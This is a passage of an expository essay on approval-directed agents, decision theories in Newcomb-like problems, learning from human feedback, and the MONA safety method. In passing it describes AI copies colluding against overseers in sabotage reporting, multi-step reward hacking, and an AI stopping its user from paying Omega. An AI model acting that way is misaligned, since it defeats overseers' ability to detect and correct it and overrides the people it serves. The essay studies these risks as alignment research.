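The notation do(a) comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. It means somebody sets the action to a from outside, so the action gives no evidence about what led to it. The agent has the same two options. An EDT agent maximises E[R | a], and a CDT agent maximises E[R | do(a)].

Once the agent has taken both boxes, even a CDT overseer believes that the opaque box is probably empty, and her best estimate of the payoff is 101,000. But if she rates every action by her best estimate, one-boxing gets 900,000 and the agent learns to one-box, which she considers a mistake. To teach the agent to two-box, she has to rate one-boxing at 500,000 and two-boxing at 501,000, even though she doesn't regard these as accurate estimates of what the agent received.

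Suppose first that the rating is outcome-based, so the overseer counts the money before she rates the action. Oesterheld assumes that her observation then tells her all that the action could tell her about the utility:

E[U | k, a, o] = E[U | k, do(a), o] = E[U | k, o].

Both kinds of overseer therefore give the same rating. An EDT agent expects

E[R | a] = Σ P(k, o | a) × E[U | k, a, o] = E[U | a],

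and a CDT agent expects

E[R | do(a)] = Σ P(k, o | do(a)) × E[U | k, do(a), o] = E[U | do(a)],

with both sums running over everything the overseer might know or observe. The final step in each line uses the law of total expectation. If someone averages the estimates they might hold after learning something, weighted by how likely each is, the result is their present estimate. The law holds for the CDT agent too, because the probabilities given do(a) are ordinary probabilities. In both cases the agent's own decision theory settles the choice.

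An action-based rating is one the overseer gives without seeing any result. Oesterheld imagines that somebody secretly invests the winnings, so only the choice itself can tell her anything about the payoff. The rating is then E[U | k, a] or E[U | k, do(a)]. If the agent follows EDT and the overseer follows CDT, the agent expects

E[R | a] = Σ P(k | a) × E[U | k, do(a)]

= Σ P(k) × E[U | k, do(a)]

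= Σ P(k | do(a)) × E[U | k, do(a)]

= E[U | do(a)].

The second and third lines rely on the assumption that the overseer's private information is independent of the action, and the last line uses the law of total expectation again. If the overseer follows EDT instead, the same law gives E[U | a] directly.

A CDT agent reaches the same results. Its past affects an action-based rating only through the action, so E[R | do(a)] = E[R | a]. Although the agent cannot cause the million to be in the box, it can cause the overseer to give a rating of 900,000.

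With a CDT agent or overseer who thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, the eight combinations come out as follows:

| Basis of the rating | Agent | Overseer | Expected rating of one-boxing | Expected rating of two-boxing | System acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | EDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | EDT |
| Outcome | EDT | CDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | EDT |
| Outcome | CDT | EDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | CDT |
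| Outcome | CDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | CDT |
| Action | EDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | EDT |
| Action | EDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | CDT |
| Action | CDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | EDT |
| Action | CDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | CDT |

Oesterheld thinks, based on a comment by Paul Christiano, that Christiano considers it crucial for the overseer to look only at the action. In that form of approval-direction, the agent no longer acts on its own decision theory.

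### Mixed cases and assumptions

Oesterheld leaves open what happens when the overseer learns something from both the action and the world. We can work out two simple mixed cases with the same numbers.

Suppose the overseer looks inside the opaque box before the agent chooses, and the agent knows this but can't see in. She rates one-boxing 1,000,000 and two-boxing 1,001,000 if the box is full, and 0 and 1,000 if it is empty. She gives these ratings whether she uses EDT or CDT, because she already knows the contents and the action is no further evidence about them. An EDT agent expects 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing and takes one box, while a CDT agent takes both. The agent's decision theory therefore determines the choice, even though the overseer doesn't wait for the result before rating it. In the bridge example, the agent's beliefs likewise determined its choice because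 it expected Hugh to know already whether the bridge would hold.

Now suppose the overseer counts the money in a random fraction w of cases and otherwise rates the action alone. With a CDT agent and an EDT overseer, one-boxing gains 799,000 in expected rating when she rates the action and loses 1,000 when she counts the money. The agent therefore takes one box if

799,000 × (1 − w) > 1,000 × w,

which holds as long as she rates the action alone in more than one case in 800. With an EDT agent and a CDT overseer, the agent takes one box if she counts the money in more than one case in 800. One-boxing wins almost every mixture because so much more money is at stake on the evidential calculation.

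Oesterheld's proofs concern a single decision, which may be the choice of a whole policy. They assume that the agent already has a model of the world and knows how the overseer will rate it. They also assume that the overseer rates by expected utility rather than, say, by whether an action breaks a moral rule, and that she knows everything the agent knows. Without this last assumption, a difference in beliefs can look like a difference in decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that has discovered that the predictor guesses at random would take both boxes under either theory, but an EDT overseer who still thinks the predictor is 90% accurate would lead it to take one.

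The graph also leaves out purely logical connections, such as the one between two copies that compute the same function, but Oesterheld expects the results to carry over to them. For longer sequences of decisions, Everitt and colleagues found two natural ways to extend EDT, depending on whether the agent treats its next action or its entire policy as evidence, but only one way to extend CDT. An overseer who rates each step by EDT would have to choose between the two extensions.

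If a designer wants to leave such judgements to the overseer, Oesterheld recommends having the overseer give her ratings before she observes anything new about the world. The ratings will be less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. If the overseer is to judge both the action and the state of the world, the designer needs to align the agent's decision theory with hers.

### A loss or a protection

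Christiano considers it an advantage that the agent loses its own decision theory, because nobody has to choose one in advance. In 2014 he argued that a goal-directed AI with a bad initial decision theory may never correct it.

A capable agent may only partly repair a bad decision theory. Oesterheld notes that CDT and EDT both recommend switching to a different theory, but only a slightly different one. Suppose a CDT agent learns that a predictor will examine it tomorrow. Making itself a one-boxer today will cause the predictor to fill the box, so it does. If the predictor examined it yesterday, becoming a one-boxer can't affect whether the box is full and costs the agent 1,000. The agent would therefore change its theory to one-box when the prediction is still to come, but keep taking both boxes when the prediction has already been made.

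An overseer can also give verdicts that don't all follow from any one simple theory. For example, she may approve of both taking one box and stroking the kitten. A simple EDT agent won't stroke the kitten, and a CDT agent won't take one box, but an approval-directed agent can do both without anyone stating a theory that explains why. Oesterheld's model doesn't cover such an overseer, because it assumes she uses the same formula every time.

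How much the agent loses by following the overseer depends on which decision theory is correct. If EDT is correct, deferring to a CDT overseer costs $799,000 in expectation. If CDT is correct, deferring to an EDT overseer costs $1,000. A person who put even a 1% probability on EDT and compared the two losses on the same scale would therefore take one box. Brian Tomasik makes much the same argument in a comment quoted in *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, and suggests replacing the million dollars with $1,001 to reverse the advantage. But it isn't clear that losses calculated under rival theories can be compared on the same scale.

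The best theory for an AI may also differ from the best theory for a person. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that several safety proposals rely on AI systems policing one another. Suppose two copies of a model each have to report any sabotage by the other. A copy that follows EDT may take its own silence as evidence that the other will stay silent too, and the two may collude against their overseers. This is a reason to prefer CDT in such a system. However, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that researchers linked to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, fear that AI companies will train systems towards CDT without noticing, leaving them worse at cooperation and open to exploitation.

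An overseer who rates individual actions can discourage collusion in one case and encourage cooperation in another. Christiano's protection depends on the overseer recognising which case she is rating. If she rates thousands of ordinary actions quickly and never notices that some involve copies or predictors, her habits will determine the agent's decision theory, just as a careless designer's choices would.

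### Choosing from whose starting point

Abram Demski uses a different kind of problem, counterfactual mugging, to support policy alignment, where the agent acts on the person's own probabilities as well as her values. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for 10. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent 1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Under either CDT or EDT, an agent that has already seen tails only loses by paying. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 10 = 495.

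Updateless decision theory tells an agent to choose the policy that looks best from a fixed starting point and to keep to it whatever it later learns, so an updateless agent pays when Omega tosses a coin. *Policy Alignment* argues that the AI's own starting point may be the wrong one. Suppose Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. The AI has had the first million digits in its memory from the beginning, while the person it serves knows at most a hundred. If the digit is unfavourable, the AI has always known that paying would lose 10, so it refuses. The person doesn't know the digit, so to her it is as good as a coin toss, and she wants the AI to pay. If Omega approaches her instead, the AI may try to stop her from paying.

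Rohin Shah thought the AI would be right to stop her, since it knows she will lose money. Demski conceded that his argument has no force for someone who wouldn't pay in counterfactual mugging anyway. The case for paying is easier to see over many different digits. If Omega's predictions follow the AI's general habits, an AI that refuses on every unfavourable digit also gets nothing on the favourable ones, while an AI that pays gains an average of 495 each time. But it is hard to say what the AI gains by paying when there is a single digit that it already knows.

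Demski therefore offered Shah a second example. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the AI will take half the contents, and $10 otherwise. The AI's memory already includes a short proof of what Omega does. A value learner knows the amount and takes everything, because all of it is more than half, so it gets $10. A person who doesn't know the amount and trusts the prediction would value taking half at $500 and taking everything at $10. A commenter objected that a proof of what Omega does would also settle what the AI does, leaving it nothing to decide. Demski answered that the AI might not recognise this, especially if Omega reasons from different axioms. The AI would then treat its choice and Omega's prediction as unrelated.

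Giving the AI less initial knowledge creates a different problem. Demski considers the Solomonoff distribution, a very broad prior that covers every computable world, with more weight on those that have short descriptions, and includes nothing in particular about Earth. Suppose this prior assigns 3% to a strange world full of Omegas and 1% to ours. The Omegas offer to promote human values in their world if the AI promotes alien values in ours. Under the prior, the expected gain from this bargain is three times the expected loss. An updateless agent would accept it and keep to it, even after learning beyond doubt that it was on Earth. Demski doesn't think this particular bargain is likely, but he finds it plausible that some strange world would have more weight than ours and offer a similar one. If the AI acts on human probabilities instead, it accepts only if people would approve.

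He concludes that the human starting point contains about the right amount of knowledge. But he accepts policy alignment only as far as he accepts updateless reasoning. He doesn't fully accept that reasoning, and he doesn't know how to combine it with beliefs that change as an agent works out more mathematics. The same question arises for an approval-directed agent, and the answer depends on when the overseer gives her ratings. If she rates the payment to Omega after learning the digit, she gives it −10 and the agent refuses. If she rates the policy of paying before she learns the digit, she gives it 495 and the agent pays.

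### Learning by trial and error

Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has beliefs and a decision theory. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues asked what an agent learns when the environment responds to its policy as well as its actions. Their main example is a self-driving car. On any one day, the harm prevented by careful driving may outweigh the delay. But if other drivers know that the car is always careful, they cut in front of it, and careful driving becomes slower and less safe.

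They studied value-based learners, which estimate the average reward of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the probability x that the agent will take one box. The expected rewards are

one-boxing: 10x

two-boxing: 10x + 5.

Two-boxing is always 5 better at a given x. The policy as a whole earns

x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x,

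which rises from 5 for an agent that always takes both boxes to 10 for one that always takes one. The best policy is to take one box every time, but a learner that compares the two actions will move away from it.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and it settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the agent takes is the best available given that it has that policy. Only constant two-boxing is ratifiable in this problem. If the learner doesn't keep exploring, a weaker condition applies, and the learner can get stuck on one-boxing because it never finds out that two-boxing pays more.

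A small change to the predictor reverses the result. If the predictor forecasts each individual choice with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't fool it by randomising, the problem becomes an ordinary one in which each action has its own average reward. The learner finds that one-boxing averages 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000, so it takes one box as an EDT agent would, even though the same algorithm behaves like a CDT agent in the other version.

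Some learners never converge on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to the one where he predicts the agent will be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. A common type of learner, which takes the action with the highest estimated value except for occasional experiments, can't maintain equal probabilities, so it never converges. Another type chooses more evenly between actions when their estimated values are close. It usually converged in simulations of a similar problem, provided it reduced its randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which even this type almost surely fails to converge.

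An overseer whose ratings depend only on the action can change what such an agent learns. If she always gives 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing, the rewards no longer depend on the policy, and a value-based learner takes one box. But an EDT overseer who knows the agent's policy may not give those ratings. An individual choice gives her no further evidence about what the predictor did, so she too rates two-boxing 5 higher. She has to rate whole policies to favour one-boxing, giving 10 for always taking one box and 5 for always taking both. In earlier work cited by Bell and colleagues, the learner usually also assigned values to policies, and was found to converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility.

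### Which theories language models follow

Language models are commonly trained with methods that adjust a policy directly, which Bell and colleagues left to later research. Asking these models is one way to find out what they have learned. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that every model its author tried preferred one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* repeated the question in early 2026 with seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, and all seven took one box.

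The 2026 poll also included Tomasik's version, which replaces the million dollars with $1,001. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes. A consistent EDT agent may have to switch too, although the post takes switching as a sign that a model wasn't reasoning from principle. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected value is about $991 for one-boxing and $1,010 for two-boxing. One-boxing is better only if the predictor is more than about 99.95% accurate. Grok 4 calculated nearly the same values as DeepSeek but still took one box.

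In a variant of the kitten problem, in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer, every model that answered chose to smoke. One-boxing and smoking together fit functional decision theory (FDT) better than CDT or a simple form of EDT. MacDermott and colleagues interpret FDT as choosing a decision rule instead of a single action, and treating every copy of the rule as changing with it. The models answered in ordinary chats, and the poll's author warns that the wording may have influenced their answers. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what produces its choices.

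DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions from Redwood Research, tests models more systematically. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, 407 of them have objectively correct answers and measure whether a model understands Newcomb-like problems. The other 130 measure which theory its answers favour. These answers can be hard to interpret. A reader's comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes a question about a programmer called Alice, whose code will train an AI to behave more in line with CDT than with EDT. Claude Opus 4.7 was asked four times whether an assistant must warn her, and it said no each time. This counts as the CDT answer, but it may only reflect the model's view of an assistant's duties.

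*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Kimi K2.6's answers changed after it was trained on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored each answer by its average result against the other 15. Training then reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average. If eight cooperate and eight defect, a cooperator averages −0.07 and a defector 1.07, so training favours defection, even though a group that always cooperates earns more than one that always defects. The method compares actions while holding the policy fixed, as in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem.

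After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the 130 DTBench questions about attitudes, 24 answers changed from EDT to CDT and 2 changed the other way. Before training, the model never said in 20 attempts that cooperating with a twin was irrational, and afterwards it said so in 18 of 20. For comparison, the researchers also questioned Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not had this training, and each preferred FDT 100 times out of 100.

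The researchers designed the training to make the effect easy to observe. They don't know how large it would be in ordinary training, where the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and other training might override it. One commenter who generally prefers FDT thought that FDT probably also recommends defecting in this setting, though the argument is more straightforward under CDT. The experiment is still relevant to Oesterheld's result that the agent's own decision theory determines its choice when ratings are based on outcomes. Kimi's rewards came from the results of the games, and training on them changed which decision theory the model endorsed.

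## Reading human feedback as reward or as a judgement of the action

When a trainer presses a "good" button after an agent acts, the agent's designer has to treat the press as either a reward or a judgement of the action. If it is a reward, the agent adds it to the rewards it expects later. The agent then has to do its own planning, as a utility learner does, because an action with a low reward may lead to higher ones. If the press is a judgement that already allows for the action's later effects, the agent only has to find the action with the best judgement. It is then a simple approval-directed agent, and the foresight has to come from the trainer.

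The same feedback can produce opposite behaviour, depending on how the agent reads it. Suppose an agent has to walk three steps along a path, and the trainer gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. Walking straight to the end earns 3, and the episode then stops. A step forward followed by a step back earns 0.5, and the agent can repeat this loop. If it maximises the undiscounted sum of feedback and has no time limit, it never has a reason to finish, because each loop adds another 0.5 to the 3 it can still earn by walking to the end. An agent that reads the feedback as a judgement of each action prefers +1 to −0.5 at every step and reaches the end in three steps.

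Discounting helps only if it is heavy. One step short of the end, finishing earns 1, while stepping back and forth for ever earns

(γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²),

which is greater than 1 when γ is above about 0.82. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore walks almost to the end and stays there, although the trainer was right about every step.

### Knox and Stone's experiments

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, were the first to point out that earlier systems trained by human feedback had all discounted the future more heavily than is usual in reinforcement learning. Their own system, TAMER, was the extreme case, with a discount factor of γ = 0. It learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

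Knox and Stone suspected that loops were the reason, because trainers praise more than they punish. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative feedback in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight trainers whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than punishment.

Their first test used a simulated car that has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Nineteen people had already trained TAMER agents on this task. Knox and Stone had new agents maximise the feedback predicted by each of the 19 resulting models of human feedback, at various discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, with the car still short of the top when the episode ended after 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted feedback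 per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents at γ = 1, and all five were repeating a loop of movements.

These trainers had taught agents that did not plan and might have given different feedback to agents that did, so in a second experiment people trained the planning agent directly. The 42 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 moves. Participants pressed one key to give +1 and another to give −1, and training stopped after five successes or 300 steps. Each participant trained an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1.

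Success fell as the discount factor γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was highly significant despite groups of only seven to ten people, and γ = 0.9 was also significantly worse than γ = 0. In 35 of the 42 cases, the trainer's feedback contained at least one loop whose total feedback was positive. Half of the trainers who punished more than they praised still created such a loop. Some people adjusted to the agent, and a trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work.

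Trainers could avoid the loops by giving only negative feedback, so that the agent would do best by finishing as soon as possible. Knox and Stone rejected this solution because some tasks can end in failure, and the trainer has to be able to tell the agent which endings are good.

Knox and Stone tried a different remedy in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013). When the robot reached the water, it went back to the start and kept collecting feedback, so finishing no longer stopped it from getting praise. In the three-step example, an agent that returns to the start earns 1 per step by walking straight and only 0.25 per step by going back and forth. Adding the same amount to all feedback, as a generous trainer might, no longer changes the best behaviour.

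After the researchers excluded unusable sessions, 107 trainers remained. Success no longer differed significantly between discount factors below 1, and agents with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Knox and Stone knew of no earlier system that had learned successfully from human feedback while giving so much weight to future reward.

They then tested what the successful agents had learned besides the route. They started the agents from ten cells off the usual route, and 18 of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 reached the water from all ten. Agents with lower discount factors generally did worse, though they may also have had less experience of those cells. In the other test, an obstacle blocked the shortest route two cells before the water, and the agents had 100 steps to find another way:

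| Discount factor | Successfully trained agents that still reached the water |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | None |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

An agent that plans can therefore learn something about the goal from human feedback and use its model of the maze to reach that goal by another route. But ten of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 failed this test. Trainers who give +1 whenever the agent moves as they would have moved teach it their route but nothing about the goal. Participants' descriptions suggest that some trained this way.

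The planning also had to be very good. The successful agent recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large environment. *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (Knox and Stone, 2015), a longer article that brings these studies together, compares it with an agent that only simulates possible futures from its present position. With this more limited planning, the median time to first reach the water rose from 70 steps to 250. Knox and Stone suspect that praise was again the cause. The agent had learned positive values for cells it had visited and still assigned zero to the rest, so it kept returning to familiar cells and the trainer had no chance to praise moves near the water.

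### Feedback that depends on current behaviour

TAMER assumes that feedback on an action depends only on the action and the state. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. Participants learned beforehand that their dog was bad (it walked through the green cells), alright (it avoided them but took a longer route) or good (it took the shortest permitted route). The dog behaved that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the longer permitted route, and participants rated each step from −50 to 50.

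All the dogs took the same first step in that round. On average, participants gave that step 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. They seem to have been judging whether the dog was improving.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as an advantage relative to the agent's current policy, π, rather than the best policy: A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

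For example, suppose three actions lead to returns of 1, 5 and 10. While the agent almost always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +4, so the trainer praises it. That advantage drops to about −5 once the agent has learned to take the best action. The best action's own advantage falls from about +9 to 0 as the agent adopts it, so praise for it also fades.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the trainer in the place of a component that reinforcement learning programs often contain. This component, called the critic, estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. After receiving feedback f on action a in state s, COACH changes the numbers θ that control the agent's behaviour by

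Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here π(s, a) is the probability of the action, the gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, and α sets the size of the change. Dividing by π(s, a) stops common actions from gaining weight just because the agent tries them more often.

If the feedback equals A^π, these changes increase the expected return on average until no small change would improve it further. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant whose feedback also reaches earlier actions converges with such feedback too. The agent can thus improve its long-term results without predicting consequences, but the trainer has to predict them, including what the agent will do next. Strictly, she would need to look inside the agent to do this, but in practice she estimates its policy by watching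 it. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train five behaviours on a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds from noisy camera images.

Feedback of this kind goes out of date as the agent learns. Averaging an early +4 for the middle action with a later −5 gives −0.5, which describes neither stage of training. A TAMER agent can unlearn a good action when the trainer stops praising it, as MacGlashan and colleagues saw in their robot study. Ratings of several actions given at the same stage avoid this problem, because V^π(s) is the same for all of them and does not affect their order.

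### Preferences based on reward or regret

Many systems now learn from comparisons instead of button presses. A person watches two short clips of behaviour, σ₁ and σ₂, and says which is better. The usual model assumes that people add up the reward within each clip:

P(σ₁ preferred) = logistic(Σr(σ₁) − Σr(σ₂)),

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any difference into a probability. The alternative is that they judge the decisions in each clip by how far they fall short of the best available ones. The regret of a clip is the sum of these shortfalls:

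regret(σ) = −Σ A*(s, a)

P(σ₁ preferred) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁)).

A* is the advantage relative to the optimal policy, so a clip in which every action is optimal has zero regret. When the results of actions are deterministic, regret also equals the value of the clip's starting state minus the sum of the reward earned in the clip and the value of its final state.

Suppose an agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Two clips start from the same place. In one, the agent takes two steps straight towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps straight away from it. Both clips earn −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. The steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent ends up four steps further from the goal than it could have been. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of people would prefer the clip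 where the agent moves towards the goal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* uses a similar pair of clips and cites work from 2022 in which the regret model fitted human preferences better than the summed-reward model did.

Regret also leaves out luck, since an action's advantage depends on its expected results, not on what happened in the clip. But calculating it means assuming that the agent will act perfectly afterwards. In Dandekar's cliff example, this assumption leads an evaluator to recommend a path on which the robot sometimes falls. In COACH, the trainer instead judges each action by what the agent would actually do next.

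### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people compare clips by regret but the learning algorithm treats their choices as comparisons of total reward, the reward function it learns is really an estimate of the advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what happens when an agent plans with this estimate. If the estimate is perfect, planning is unnecessary but does no harm, since using the advantage as a reward is a form of shaping that leaves the best actions the same. The best action always has an advantage of 0 and no action has more, so an agent that always takes the best action gets the highest possible total, 0, whatever the discount factor.

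A loop can't have a positive total under these scores either. The trainer in the three-step example gave +1 for forward and −0.5 for back, so a loop totaled 0.5. Subtracting 1 from each score leaves 0 for the best action and −1.5 for the other, which brings the loop's total to −1.5. But the learner can't tell from comparisons between clips of equal length which version is right, because adding a constant to every step changes both totals equally. The constant doesn't matter to an agent that just picks the action with the highest score, but it can determine whether an agent that adds up the scores ever finishes.

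The paper tested this in simulation, with preferences generated by the regret model. In 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, planning with the learned advantage gave different results from picking the action with the highest score in only 75. In 73 of these, the total learned advantage around the highest-scoring loop predicted which method would do better. If the total was positive, the planning agent avoided finishing, and if it was negative, the agent was pushed to finish, whether or not that was the right thing to do. In the other two runs, both methods were close to optimal.

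Adding clips to the training data that continue after the task is over, when the agent stays where it is and earns 0, removes some of this bias. These clips give the learner a fixed point for its scale. In 30 grid worlds, they brought the highest score in each state closer to 0 and significantly improved the planning agent's results with nearly every amount of data. Even with these clips, a bias for or against finishing remains common, according to the paper.

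Treating the learned advantage as a reward also let a program learn by trial and error from less experience than it needed with the true reward, because the best action at each step already had the highest score. The paper suggests this helps explain why methods based on summed reward work well in practice even though they describe people's preferences badly. Simply taking the action with the highest score is still easier than using the scores as rewards.

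### The case of language models

The companies that built ChatGPT, Llama 2 and similar models trained them on people's comparisons of responses. The companies trained a "reward model" to predict the comparisons, then trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. A conversation can last many turns, but this training treats each response as a separate task, which is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0.

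This is hard to justify if the scores are rewards. A clarifying question may earn little reward but make the next answer much better, so an agent that adds up rewards should count both turns. The comparisons don't indicate which discount factor to use, because each covers a single response, with no later reward to discount. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, this problem doesn't arise if people compare responses by regret. In that case, someone who prefers the clarifying question has already counted the better answer it will lead to. The score is an advantage, and the model should choose the highest-scoring response whatever the discount factor.

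The training program is the same under both interpretations, but the source of the foresight differs. On the regret interpretation, a language model trained this way closely resembles an approval-directed agent that makes one decision per turn, and it plans across turns only as well as the evaluators did. The model may still generate each response word by word, but this is a search for one action and involves no further contact with the user. The argument doesn't show that evaluators think several turns ahead. If they judge only the response in front of them, their scores leave out its effects on later turns, and the training doesn't add them.

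Developers who want a model to learn from what happens later in real conversations would need an actual reward. The regret model offers a way to infer one, but the program must re-estimate the optimal advantages each time its guess about the reward changes. The paper describes this as an open research problem for tasks as complex as conversation.

### When the environment changes

In the corridor with the swapped buttons, the agent that had learned advantages went the wrong way. The formula for the advantage shows why. If actions have certain results and there is no discounting, then

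A*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s),

where s′ is the next state. The reward r may stay the same when the world changes, but the values V* include everything that used to follow from each state.

Suppose a delivery robot gets a penalty of 1 for every minute a delivery takes. It has learned that a short route of 3 minutes has an advantage of 0 and a long route of 5 minutes has an advantage of −2. Roadworks then lengthen the short route to 9 minutes, so the correct advantages are now −4 for the short route and 0 for the long one. Even if the robot's world model includes the roadworks, it still takes the short route, because it cannot separate the −2 into the penalty per minute and the old travel times.

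New ratings would solve the problem, and so would predicted ratings if the agent expects its overseer to know about the roadworks, as it expected Hugh to know about the bridge. A table of old ratings wouldn't help, and neither would an overseer who hasn't heard about the roadworks.

### Confusing reward with value

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a more harmful confusion, in which the learner treats the value of a state as its reward. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. If it can't tell the two cases apart, it may pursue something the person wanted only as a means.

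They define the confusion precisely. Let r be the true reward of a state and V its value under the best way of acting, measured relative to the average reward. A learned reward r̂ conflates the two to degree β if, apart from its scale and zero point,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV,

with β above 0 and at most 1.

Their main example has three states, which we can picture as ordinary life, packing and a holiday. An ordinary day is worth 0, a day of packing −1 and a day of holiday, say, 100. On each ordinary day, there is a 1% chance that the person can start packing. After a day of packing, they can leave on holiday or keep packing, and after the holiday they return to ordinary life. The best plan is to start packing whenever possible and leave after one day. A full cycle then lasts 102 days on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per day.

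If the learned reward gives packing +1 instead of −1, the truly best plan appears to earn 101 in 102 days, slightly less than 1 per day, while packing for ever appears to earn exactly 1 per day. The agent therefore packs for ever, at a true reward of −1 per day, the worst possible result. A conflation of about 2% is enough to cause this, because packing is almost as valuable as the holiday it leads to. If an ordinary day has a value of 0, packing has a value of about 97 and the holiday about 99.

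Marklund and colleagues show how a standard method can learn such a reward. They assume people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it ends. If the learner assumes people judge only the reward, and each comparison is between two single moves from the same state, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. In the holiday example, the agent then packs forever even if the holiday is worth only slightly more than 1. With longer clips, the learned reward mixes reward and value, which can still cause the problem.

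This result is consistent with the finding that mistaking an advantage for a reward is often harmless, because an advantage subtracts the value of the state the agent is leaving. Another day of packing starts and ends in the same state, so the two values cancel and its advantage is about −1.97, made up of the day's negative reward and the average reward the agent forgoes. An agent that adds up advantages therefore leaves for the holiday, while one that adds up values collects 97 for every day it stays.

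The same values cause no trouble if the agent uses them to judge where each move leads. After a day of packing, it compares about 99 for leaving with 97 for staying, so it leaves. Better planning doesn't help an agent that adds up the values, because planning is how it discovers that packing forever scores best.

Marklund and colleagues prove their result on slight conflation only for this three-state example, and they expect their definition to be too strict for most real cases. They think the danger is greatest when high-reward states are hard to revisit but an unpleasant state that leads to them is easy to stay in. As a more realistic case, they discuss a 2018 study of agents that played Atari games with learned rewards, which tended to be heavily shaped.

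## Limiting planning to what the overseer can foresee

An agent that ignores later feedback, as TAMER does, can't learn to repeat a loop of actions to collect praise. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), from Google DeepMind, uses the same restriction as a safety measure. Training credits each action only with that step's reward, which includes the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from the overseer's forecasts, not from discovering that a plan worked.

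MONA targets reward hacks in which the agent needs at least two steps to get the high score, so an overseer may see nothing wrong with any single step. It doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as a chatbot flattering its user.

The usual defence against reward hacking is to notice the bad behaviour and change the reward. MONA works even if the overseer doesn't recognise a hack, as long as she has no reason to approve of the steps that would set one up.

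### One step of reward and a forecast

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to take the action a in state s that maximises the expected return,

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

A MONA agent takes the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects.

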